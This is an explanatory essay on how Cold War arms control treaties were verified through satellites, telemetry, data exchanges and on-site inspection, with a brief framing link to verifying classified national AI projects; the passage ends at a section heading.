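# From satellites to inspectors: how Cold War arms control came to open secret sites, and what that suggests for classified AI projects

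## What arms control treaties have to check, and the two ways of checking it

Arms control treaties are agreements between states to limit, reduce or ban particular weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their nuclear forces in the late 1960s and signed five agreements before the Soviet state collapsed in 1991. The United States and Russia signed three more between 1993 and 2010, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). Each government had to check that the other was complying. It could do this from outside the other's territory, with satellites, radars and other sensors, or from inside, with inspectors. For most of the Cold War, the Americans could check only from outside, because Moscow regarded inspection as legalized spying.

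The history matters again because governments may run classified AI projects while wanting assurance about their rivals' projects. A classified AI project develops advanced AI and keeps its facilities, methods or results secret for national security. American and Soviet leaders faced the same problem with missiles, and their treaties show how far two hostile states would go in opening secret sites to each other.

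The weapons at issue were mostly missiles. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, far enough to reach one country's heartland from the other's. Intermediate-range missiles have a shorter range but could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory. The warhead is the part that explodes, and the launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires the missile. Both sides also built missiles with several warheads that could each go to a separate target, a payload called a MIRV. The Soviet SS-20, an intermediate-range missile carried on a road vehicle, had three warheads.

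The treaties of the 1970s limited launchers rather than warheads, because a silo is large and stays in place, while a warhead is small and hidden under the missile's nose cone. In *The Verification Issue*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dewey (1987) explained that nobody could verify the number of warheads without the inspections that Moscow refused. Later negotiators limited warheads through counting rules, which are agreed conventions for turning something observable into a number that counts against a limit. A rule might count every missile of one type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, whatever it actually carried.

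### Why rivals want limits, and what cheating would gain

Rivals can benefit from arms control even without goodwill. A government that distrusts its rival has to plan against whatever the rival might build, and without reliable information it tends to plan for the worst. A limit on weapons narrows the range of threats it has to plan for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2020), supporters value arms control for transparency, easier military planning and protection against surprise. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) treats military balance as the central aim, meaning that neither side should be able to disarm the other in a surprise attack or need to enter an arms race to prevent one.

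The deeper a treaty's cuts, the more a country could gain by cheating. Podvig and Woolf point out that some agreements set limits at force levels the two sides would probably have chosen anyway, so exceeding them would have brought little military benefit. But the treaties of 1987 and 1991 made real reductions, and as permitted forces shrink, a hidden missile makes up a larger share of what is left.

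Dewey used the SS-20 as an example. Suppose Moscow accepted the American estimate that it had 440 launchers but really had 800, a figure he offered only as conceivable. Cutting the force in half would leave 220 on paper. Dewey reckoned that 400 would remain, which assumes that the Soviets halved their true total. If they cheated, they could destroy 220 of the launchers they admitted to and keep 580. Dewey noted that a complete ban makes the problem easier, because the permitted number is zero and no one has to agree on a starting total before recognising a banned missile.

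The larger fear was "breakout", a concealed build-up that one side would reveal, or use, once it had a decisive lead. In a study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US government, thought the Soviets might consider the advantages of breakout large enough to justify attempting it.

Evidence of cheating is of little use once the cheater has gained its advantage. The government that finds a violation needs time to complain, hear an explanation and, if that fails, change its own forces or leave the treaty. According to Podvig and Woolf, negotiators therefore tried to write treaties under which even a significant violation would leave the injured side enough time to respond. The slow pace of weapons programmes helped. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), estimated that a major new weapon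 needed at least ten years from research to deployment. They assumed, pessimistically in their view, that American intelligence had only an even chance of noticing each of the four stages after research: development, testing, production and deployment. The chance of missing all four would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent.

That calculation is too optimistic because it treats the stages as independent. A state that has learned to hide its testing may well be good at hiding its factories too. The calculation also applies only to new designs. Extra copies of an existing missile need no development or testing, so only two stages remain, and by the same arithmetic the cheat has a one in four chance of going undetected.

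### Collecting evidence and judging it

Monitoring is the collection of evidence, such as photographs, radar tracks, intercepted signals and inspectors' measurements. Verification is the judgement a government makes from that evidence about whether other parties are complying with the treaty. Analysts in the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) called that judgement "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". The evidence usually has gaps and the treaty text may be vague, so political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether they can accept the risk.

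The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence separated the two steps in October 1979, when the Senate was considering SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. Its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) graded the country's ability to monitor the treaty. Confidence was high or high-moderate for most of the limits on numbers, high to moderate for most of the limits on weapons' characteristics, and low for some provisions. According to a footnote, the grades referred to the chance of detection and implied nothing about the military importance of whatever went undetected.

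In a statement of 5 October 1979, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the White House held that the committee's findings justified calling the treaty "adequately verifiable", a phrase the committee had not used in its published findings. Others drew the opposite conclusion, and Dewey later argued that doubts about verification were crucial to SALT II's failure. Mayhew and colleagues instead attribute the failure to ratify it to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

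An everyday comparison may help with the methods of monitoring. Suppose two rival haulage firms agree to keep no more than twenty lorries each.

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites, radars, seismometers and signal interception, when it uses them to check another state's compliance. Using them is like watching a rival's yard from across the road. The watcher can count the lorries in the open, but can't count those in the shed or see what any of them is carrying. Milburn and Watman put the best resolution of American satellites in 1979 at between six inches and a foot from 100 miles up, before allowing for haze and cloud. Analysts could use pictures of that quality to find new silos and count submarines in a construction yard. Both superpowers would have run these systems for ordinary military intelligence even without a treaty.

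Cooperative measures are steps a state takes to make itself easier to monitor. Under arms control treaties, states displayed missiles in the open for satellites to photograph. In data exchanges, they gave each other lists of weapons, sites and technical characteristics. They also left some or all telemetry uncoded. Telemetry is the data a missile transmits by radio during a test flight, and a rival who can read it learns a good deal about what the missile can do.

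On-site inspection means checking with people or agreed instruments at the other side's facility. An inspector can enter a shed and, if the agreement allows, look inside a trailer. American analysts often class inspection as a cooperative measure too, since it needs the host's consent. Unlike other cooperative measures, it brings foreigners close to things the host wants to hide, which mattered greatly to both governments.

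Negotiators eventually developed several forms of on-site inspection. Facilities that a state names in the data exchange are called declared sites and are open to agreed inspections. In a short-notice inspection, the inspecting side chooses a declared site and announces the visit only hours ahead, which leaves the host little time to move anything. A suspect-site inspection covers a place the host has not declared but the other side thinks may hide banned activity. In portal monitoring, inspectors keep a permanent post at a factory's gates and perimeter and check what leaves, but they do not enter the plant.

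The methods depend on one another. Mayhew and colleagues describe a system that emerged in the 1980s, in which the two sides regularly exchanged data and each checked some of the other's by satellite and by visit. Inspectors did not have to see everything, as long as they could visit enough places, unpredictably enough, that a side giving false data risked being caught.

### Six treaties and their methods

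The dates below are those of signature.

| Year | Treaty | What it limited | Main method of checking | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | NTM | Still in force |
| 1972 | SALT I (Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Interim Agreement) | Missile-defence sites; construction of new ICBM launchers | NTM, with a promise not to interfere with them | US left the missile-defence treaty in 2002; Interim Agreement expired |
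| 1979 | SALT II | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles | NTM, helped by some cooperative measures | Never entered into force |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | NTM, data exchange, on-site inspection, portal monitoring | Inspections ended 2001; treaty ended 2019 |
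| 1991 | START | 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | As for INF, plus warhead inspections, suspect-site inspections and shared telemetry | In force 1994 to 2009 |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads | NTM, data exchange, fewer and simpler inspections | Expired 2026 |

Governments chose what to limit largely by what they could check. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. They settled for banning the explosions that each could detect from outside.

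Monitoring can verify a limit only if the parties agree on what counts toward it, as the Moscow Treaty of 2002 showed. The treaty capped each side at 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define which warheads counted and had no verification provisions of its own. START inspections and data exchanges between the two governments were still under way, but the Congressional Research Service concluded that neither side could confirm the other's figure, because each declared the number it wanted to count.

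### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In the 1970s American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. Milburn and Watman considered verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter the other side from a significant violation. Under either definition, a treaty could be adequately verifiable even if small violations went undetected.

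Ronald Reagan's administration rejected this as too lax. Reagan gave his reasons in a secret directive of early 1987, since published as the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. He alleged that the Soviets kept violating agreements, and complained that they had impeded American checks on SALT II by encrypting nearly all their missile telemetry. Any new agreement, he wrote, had to be "effectively verifiable". Under this standard, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States should also be able to detect violations that posed no military danger, because it would suffer politically if Moscow appeared to break treaties at will.

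A large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was a violation of this kind. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that it was a clear-cut breach of the 1972 missile-defence treaty but had no military significance as a means of shooting down American missiles. Failing to spot such a radar would have been tolerable by the 1970s standard but not by Reagan's.

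The difference between "adequate" and "effective" verification shrank when officials had to defend a treaty of their own. Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser and negotiator, told senators in the INF hearings that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. This was very nearly the old definition of "adequate". He claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's wording in 1992 and added that the checks should also reveal patterns of marginal violations. The method probably changed more than the definition, since in Dewey's account "effective" came to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection.

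Neither word meant certainty. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that specialists avoided even the term "verifiability" because it implied an absolute capability that nobody could attain. They spoke instead of levels of confidence, from high to very low. Residual uncertainty is the chance of undetected cheating that remains after all the agreed checks, and how much of it a government will accept depends partly on politics. Allan Krass's *The politics of verification*, part of a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treated adequacy as subjective, with groups interpreting it differently according to their interests. Krass also suspected that some officials called agreements unverifiable because they did not want them. His example was the Reagan administration's case against banning anti-satellite weapons, a ban that other analysts thought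 highly verifiable.

Inspectors reduced the remaining uncertainty but did not eliminate it. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 239 of a shorter-range type, the SS-23. In early 1990, well after the deadline for eliminating that type, East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own SS-23s, which the US government had not known were there. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have 72 undeclared missiles in total, equal to about 4 per cent of everything the Soviets had destroyed but nearly a quarter of all the SS-23s then accounted for. Moscow replied that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, and none of the three countries was a party to it. The US government concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the treaty's rules on elimination. Hafemeister records that American negotiators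 had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States.

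## Why the Soviet Union refused inspectors from 1946 to 1985

In its arms negotiations with the Soviet Union between 1946 and 1970, the United States always asked for some form of on-site inspection. Moscow "usually but not invariably" replied that inspection before general and complete disarmament was only an excuse for espionage, according to *The Faces of Verification*, by the RAND analyst Perry (1977). Several times Soviet negotiators accepted inspection in principle, then disagreed with the Americans about when it should begin, how much inspectors could see and who could send them.

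### From the Baruch Plan to the test ban

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, including the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the speech as printed by Atomic Archive, argues that this would make inspection easier, because if only the authority could lawfully run such plants, any other plant would be a clear sign of danger. The authority's staff could enter each country freely, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

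That order suited the Americans, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had the bomb. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and left the system of control vague.

Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, soon saw that their position looked like opposition to any checking at all. In cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Molotov reported on 7 November that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it did not mention international control. He suggested calling for "special inspection bodies", and Stalin approved two days later. In December a UN commission endorsed a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, and the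 plan never took effect. The next year Soviet diplomats proposed an inspection commission with limited rights, again subject to the veto.

Probably no inspection clause could have rescued the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Americans had mixed motives too. In a telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946), their ambassador in Moscow called inspection "the basic issue". He suggested offering "unhampered inspection" of all military establishments, if Washington could do so sincerely, because a refusal would expose Soviet pretensions. State Department officials commented that the United States might not want such inspection itself (State Department, 1946).

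At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, known as Open Skies. He suggested that the two countries exchange "blueprints" of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records what he told his advisers about the Soviet reaction a week later. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, had told him that the proposal was impractical, mainly propaganda and unrelated to reducing arms. Khrushchev preferred a Soviet plan from May, under which inspectors at ports and airports would watch for armies moving forward. Eisenhower thought this would take too many inspectors. He offered to accept it anyway if Khrushchev accepted Open Skies, but Khrushchev did not reply.

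The two plans would have exposed different things. Inspectors at a port would see troops and equipment passing through, while aircraft could photograph bomber bases and factories anywhere in the country. Some Americans disliked Open Skies too. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" flights.

Scientists made more progress than the politicians. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, four in each bloc, met in Geneva to work out how governments could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. In August they recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, with inspectors visiting the sites of tremors that the network could not identify. The Soviet scientists agreed. A few months later, American scientists studied new underground tests and concluded that many more earthquakes would look like explosions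 than the experts had thought, so a ban would need either more stations or more visits.

The difficulty was confined to underground tests. An explosion in the air, in space or under water produces debris, radiation or sound that foreign instruments can detect from far away. An underground explosion may produce little except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. In principle the waves differ, because an explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while rock slipping along a fault pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But if the event is small or distant, the first movement can be too faint to show which it was, and someone has to go to the site and look for drilling equipment or radioactivity.

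By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements rather than seismologists' estimates.

Some rough arithmetic supports Daley. Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors a year on Soviet territory, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding the test with three visits and a 10 per cent chance with seven. If five of the 70 were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 20 per cent with three visits and 42 per cent with seven. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, and even a modest risk of exposure might deter cheating. But four extra visits would hardly have made an unsafe ban safe.

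The two governments also disagreed about how the visits would work. They settled neither question, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests. Two decades later, in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, the American air force colonel Shearer (1985) still gave the difficulty of telling small explosions from earthquakes as the main reason there was no complete ban.

### Was inspection really espionage?

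Soviet officials had good grounds for suspicion. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites a 1951 CIA study of how the two countries might inspect each other's forces. The CIA's analysts expected the United States to gain more "collateral" information, such as the state of the economy, the quality of weapons and the standard of training, because Soviet society was so closed. In atomic research, however, they thought the Soviets would "gain heavily", and they recommended limits on inspection to protect American secrets.

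Moscow's insistence on disarming first also had some logic. In a 1959 proposal to the UN, Soviet diplomats acknowledged that disarmament needed inspection, but argued that until disarmament was complete, a rival could use what its inspectors learned against the host. They suggested expanding inspection as weapons disappeared. But the first cuts would then have come with the weakest checks, when neither side had any reason to trust the other.

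American officials understood the military worry. A top-secret 1963 paper for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their online appendix, warned that access to Soviet territory might yield "additional target information". Such information would help the United States in a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it could fire them.

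The Soviet missile force of 1961 shows why targets mattered so much. Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles for years, and many Americans believed their country was falling behind. In June 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 50 to 100. By September, with better satellite photographs, the agencies had cut the figure to between 10 and 25.

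Secrecy was very important for such a small force. Inspectors would have shown the Americans that the threat was mostly bluff and where to aim. American officials had so little information that they studied Khrushchev's speeches for evidence. According to a note attached to Boggs's March 1960 minutes of a National Security Council meeting, an intelligence estimate that winter had used as a source one of his speeches, which mentioned a slowdown in Soviet bomber production.

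Democracies have hidden weakness in the same way. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed international inspection because its stocks of some war materials had fallen "to a dangerously low level", a shortage that was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it.

Secrecy also had a cost for Moscow, because Khrushchev's bluff gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles.

Soviet weakness explains the refusals of the 1950s and early 1960s better than the later ones. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, and American satellites had photographed its silos. Inspectors would have revealed few new targets, yet Moscow flatly rejected inspection again in 1970.

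Shearer thought the deeper reason was keeping control at home. The small group that ran the country restricted what its people knew and whom they met, and it treated inspection as a matter for the defence ministry and the KGB, the security service. The 1963 paper had listed a similar fear second, that inspectors would be a source of authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control.

The Soviet Union also had less to gain from inspection than the United States did, because its analysts could already read congressional hearings, defence budgets and the trade magazine *Aviation Week*. If both countries admitted inspectors, Moscow would give up a large advantage in secrecy.

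Soviet officials changed their definition of espionage when it suited them. In 1960 a Soviet writer on international law called spying by satellite unlawful. In July 1963, Perry records, Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in checking a test ban. By then the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites and could do little about the American ones, but it could still keep inspectors out.

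Moscow did agree to inspection where there was little to hide:

| Agreement | What the Soviet Union accepted | Why it was easier to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Access to all areas at any time | No Soviet territory and few facilities |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Visits to stations and vehicles on the Moon and other bodies | No Soviet territory |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Inspection of facilities on the seabed | Outside Soviet territory |
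| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, 1976 | American observers at some explosions inside the Soviet Union | No access to weapons |

The 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation, was the first arms control treaty in which Moscow agreed to admit American observers to Soviet territory. But the host chose the site and date, so it could keep the observers well away from its weapons. The US Senate had still not approved the treaty when Shearer wrote, so the precedent had not been put into practice. Still, these agreements suggest that Soviet leaders objected to inspection of military sites at home rather than to inspection on principle.

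### Coe and Vaynman's model

Two rivals in an arms race could in theory agree to keep the same balance of power at lower cost, but they rarely do. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. They therefore ask what a state loses by doing that.

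In their model, State B may secretly invest in new arms, and State A wants to stop it. In each round, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as attacking B or building more weapons of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm. If it keeps them out, A has to rely on satellites and spies. If it lets them in, A is more likely to catch B arming, but A also learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

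A deal has to pass two tests. The first is that B must expect to lose by cheating. In slightly simplified notation, this means:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. G is what new arms would be worth to B compared with being caught and punished, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one round, and k is its cost. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race. A can withdraw B's share of that value if it discovers the effort, either because the new arms appear or because monitors detect the effort first, with probability τ. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because both sides care a little less about the next round than about this one. The inequality gives the lowest chance of detection that will deter B. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

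The second test, the security requirement, protects B. A must not learn so much from monitoring that it would rather attack or out-arm B than keep the deal, so the test caps how much access A can have. An agreement is possible only if the access needed to deter B is no greater than the access B can safely allow. If satellites alone pass the first test, the two states can agree without inspectors.

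A simpler version with invented numbers shows how the tests interact. Suppose B gains 60 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if A catches it. B can then expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is above 60 per cent. Suppose also that keeping the deal is worth 25 to A. The factory that A wants to check either stands alone or is inside a missile base full of other secrets.

| Access | Chance of detection | B's expected gain from cheating | A's gain from exploiting what it learns: factory alone | A's gain from exploiting what it learns: factory in a missile base |
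|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to declared sites | 70% | −10 | 10 | 35 |
| Visits anywhere | 95% | −35 | 40 | 80 |

If the factory stands alone, visits to declared sites make a deal possible. B would lose by cheating, and A would gain only 10 by exploiting what it learned, less than the 25 it gets from keeping the deal. Visits to any site would deter B more strongly, but A would then gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal, so B would refuse them. If the factory is inside a missile base, no level of access makes a deal possible. Satellites do not deter B from cheating, and either kind of visit lets A gain more than 25 by exploiting what it learned. The two states end up in an arms race that both would have preferred to avoid.

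The model also suggests that a refusal is poor evidence of cheating, because a state with nothing illegal to hide may still turn inspectors away to protect its other secrets. Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed visits to these places, senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

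The second case is the period between the world wars. The naval powers limited battleships without inspectors because spies could see a battleship under construction, and building one took years. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, since civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscripts could quickly expand an army. Checking such limits would have required inspectors, whom Britain and others would not accept.

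In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers that required inspections. Moscow rejected the inspections, and American officials privately disliked them too, partly because they might reveal warhead designs. By 1972 satellites could count launchers well enough that the SALT I agreements did not need inspectors. The INF Treaty later became possible once both governments judged a narrower form of inspection safe enough.

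Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but we can't tell from this figure how much of that spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

They also suggest what might make agreement easier. Better remote sensing reduces the need for visits, and open societies have fewer secrets to lose. A neutral inspectorate could limit its reports to whether a state was complying, although Iraq's experience shows why a host might not trust one.

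One objection is that the model assumes both sides already want to negotiate. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that enforcement matters only once rivals are open to a deal. The Baruch Plan fits this objection well, because if Gromyko was right about Stalin, even perfectly safe inspections would have made no difference in 1946.

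Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments negotiate to gain an advantage as well as for stability or disarmament. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. That is true, but the two sides still have to agree on who will be ahead.

Others blame domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that if inspection were harmless, leaders could accept as much of it as their most suspicious critics demanded. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role in her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network, she argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can help rivals reach an agreement.

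The model is also hard to test, because nobody can directly measure how dangerous a government thinks inspection is. Internal Soviet records are scarce, so much of the evidence about Soviet fears comes from Moscow's public statements and American officials' guesses about its motives. Those fears could also change quickly. Soviet leaders rejected inspections in the early 1980s but accepted them in 1987, though they still had many of the same missiles and factories to protect.

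## How satellites and signals intelligence verified the SALT treaties, and what they missed

The SALT agreements gave neither side the right to visit the other's missile bases. Each government used intelligence equipment it already owned to check the other's compliance. This was true of SALT II and of both parts of SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement on launchers. SALT II never entered into force, but the United States stayed within its limits until November 1986, when it exceeded one of them by deploying a bomber with cruise missiles.

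### From a photograph to a complaint

American monitoring began with photographs. CORONA satellites, which first returned pictures in 1960, photographed large areas at low resolution, and analysts used the pictures to find targets worth a closer look. GAMBIT satellites took detailed pictures of a few of those targets, which analysts could use to estimate, for instance, a missile's range. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, reports that both types dropped their film to Earth in capsules, and several days could pass before anyone in Washington looked at it. HEXAGON, which first flew in June 1971, combined CORONA's coverage with something like GAMBIT's detail.

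This was quick enough for silos, which take months to dig and leave excavations, roads and fences that a satellite can photograph repeatedly. By 1968 analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, because CORONA would have shown them. An American estimate posted by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers on 1 October 1972 at 1,527.

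Photographs show much less about what a missile can do. To learn that, the United States intercepted telemetry from test flights, using ground stations around the Soviet Union, ships and aircraft near the landing area, and from 1970 a satellite called RHYOLITE. Radars tracked the missile and the objects it released. If analysts knew the thrust of the last stage and its acceleration just before the fuel ran out, they could calculate how much weight it was pushing. From that they could estimate the missile's throw-weight, which is the combined weight of its warheads, the device that releases them and any decoys.

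In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side promised to use its national technical means in keeping with international law, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. Article V of the Interim Agreement, in the text reprinted by the National Academies, contains the same promises, as does Article XV of SALT II. None of the three required either side to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so.

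Disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body of diplomats, officers and technical experts that met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Neither side could publish the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in its *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that this rule had made the exchanges unusually candid. Allan Krass stressed in *Technology and politics*, another chapter of his 1985 SIPRI book, that the commission existed to keep the agreements working. Its members treated an apparent violation as a problem to solve and did not try to establish guilt.

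In 1973 American intelligence noticed about 150 new silos at Soviet ICBM fields, although the Interim Agreement banned new launchers. They were cylindrical, with the blow-away doors and suspension equipment of a missile silo. When asked about them, Soviet officials said they were protected control posts. The Americans kept watching, discussed the matter again in 1975 and 1976, and closed it in early 1977 after concluding that the Soviets were using the silos as control posts. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a hostile account of the Soviet record, still treated possible conversion of the silos as a concern, but acknowledged that Moscow was unlikely to risk installing 150 illegal missiles where satellites were bound to find them.

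The commission also handled a real breach. SALT I let the Soviets add submarine missiles beyond a certain number only if they dismantled older launchers. In 1976 they fell behind on dismantling 41 of these launchers and told the commission before the Americans complained. They promised to finish by 1 June and to start no more sea trials of missile submarines until they had. The State Department later reported that they had kept both promises, apart from minor procedural discrepancies.

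### Limits that a satellite could check

Negotiators wrote the limits around what this equipment could detect. Satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a closed silo, but radars and intercepted telemetry can show a test missile releasing its warheads. A country can hardly trust a MIRV that it has never tested. Under SALT II, once either side had flown a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried only one. Likewise, if one launcher held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers.

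The drafters also saw that a tester might get round this by having a missile practise aiming and releasing ten warheads while releasing only six. They therefore barred a missile from making more release manoeuvres in a test than its permitted number of warheads, whether or not it released any. For each existing type of ICBM, that number was the most warheads it had already flown with: four for the Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven but carried no more than three in service, and the United States promised to keep it at three.

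SALT II had four main ceilings, each inside the one above it:

| What counted | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles alone | 1,200 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

The rule on launchers was hardest to apply at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine. They had 180 silos of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19. Some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but the silos looked the same from above. Iklé's 1976 *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that American intelligence had "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators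 said that more of the silos held SS-11s than SS-19s, which would mean at most 89 SS-19s. They would count SS-19 launchers everywhere else as MIRVed, but wanted to treat these two fields as a special case.

The United States could not check the Soviet account without opening the silos. The final treaty made that unnecessary by counting all 180 as MIRVed:

| SS-19s actually in the 180 silos | Warheads they could carry | Launchers counted as MIRVed, by contents | Launchers counted as MIRVed, under SALT II |
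|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| 89 | 534 | 89 | 180 |
| 180 | 1,080 | 180 | 180 |

The 180 silos used up 22 per cent of the Soviet allowance of 820 MIRVed ICBMs. If the Soviet account was true, the rule kept the Soviets from deploying at least 91 MIRVed ICBMs elsewhere that the limit would otherwise have allowed, or 546 warheads if those had been SS-19s. The rule also meant that neither side had to argue about what a particular silo held, and that the Soviets could gain nothing under the treaty by misreporting it. However, American military planners still did not know whether the two fields held a few hundred warheads or more than a thousand.

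Aircraft needed a different solution, because the same airframe could serve as a bomber or a tanker. SALT II exempted an aircraft from the bomber count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a bomber's job. Sealing the bomb bay might qualify, but repainting the aircraft would not. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers that looked too much like Myasishchev bombers, and promised to alter them within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

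Vague treaty wording could make compliance impossible to judge, even from clear pictures. In SALT I the two sides agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but did not specify whether the limit applied to width, depth or both. The volume of a cylinder grows with the square of its diameter, so widening a silo by 15 per cent adds about 32 per cent to its volume (1.15² = 1.32). Deepening it by 15 per cent as well brings the increase to 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52).

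The United States also wanted to stop the Soviets replacing light missiles with much larger ones. Moscow would not agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, so the Americans issued their own, based on volume. The SS-11, then the largest light missile, had a volume of 69 cubic metres. Its replacement, the SS-19, had about 100, and the Soviets fitted it into the old silos without exceeding the limit on enlarging them. American intelligence detected the change easily, but the treaty's wording did not prohibit it, because Moscow had never accepted the American definition. SALT II capped the growth in volume at 32 per cent and defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the SS-19, which allowed the Soviets to keep it.

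### Treaties that relied on secret satellites

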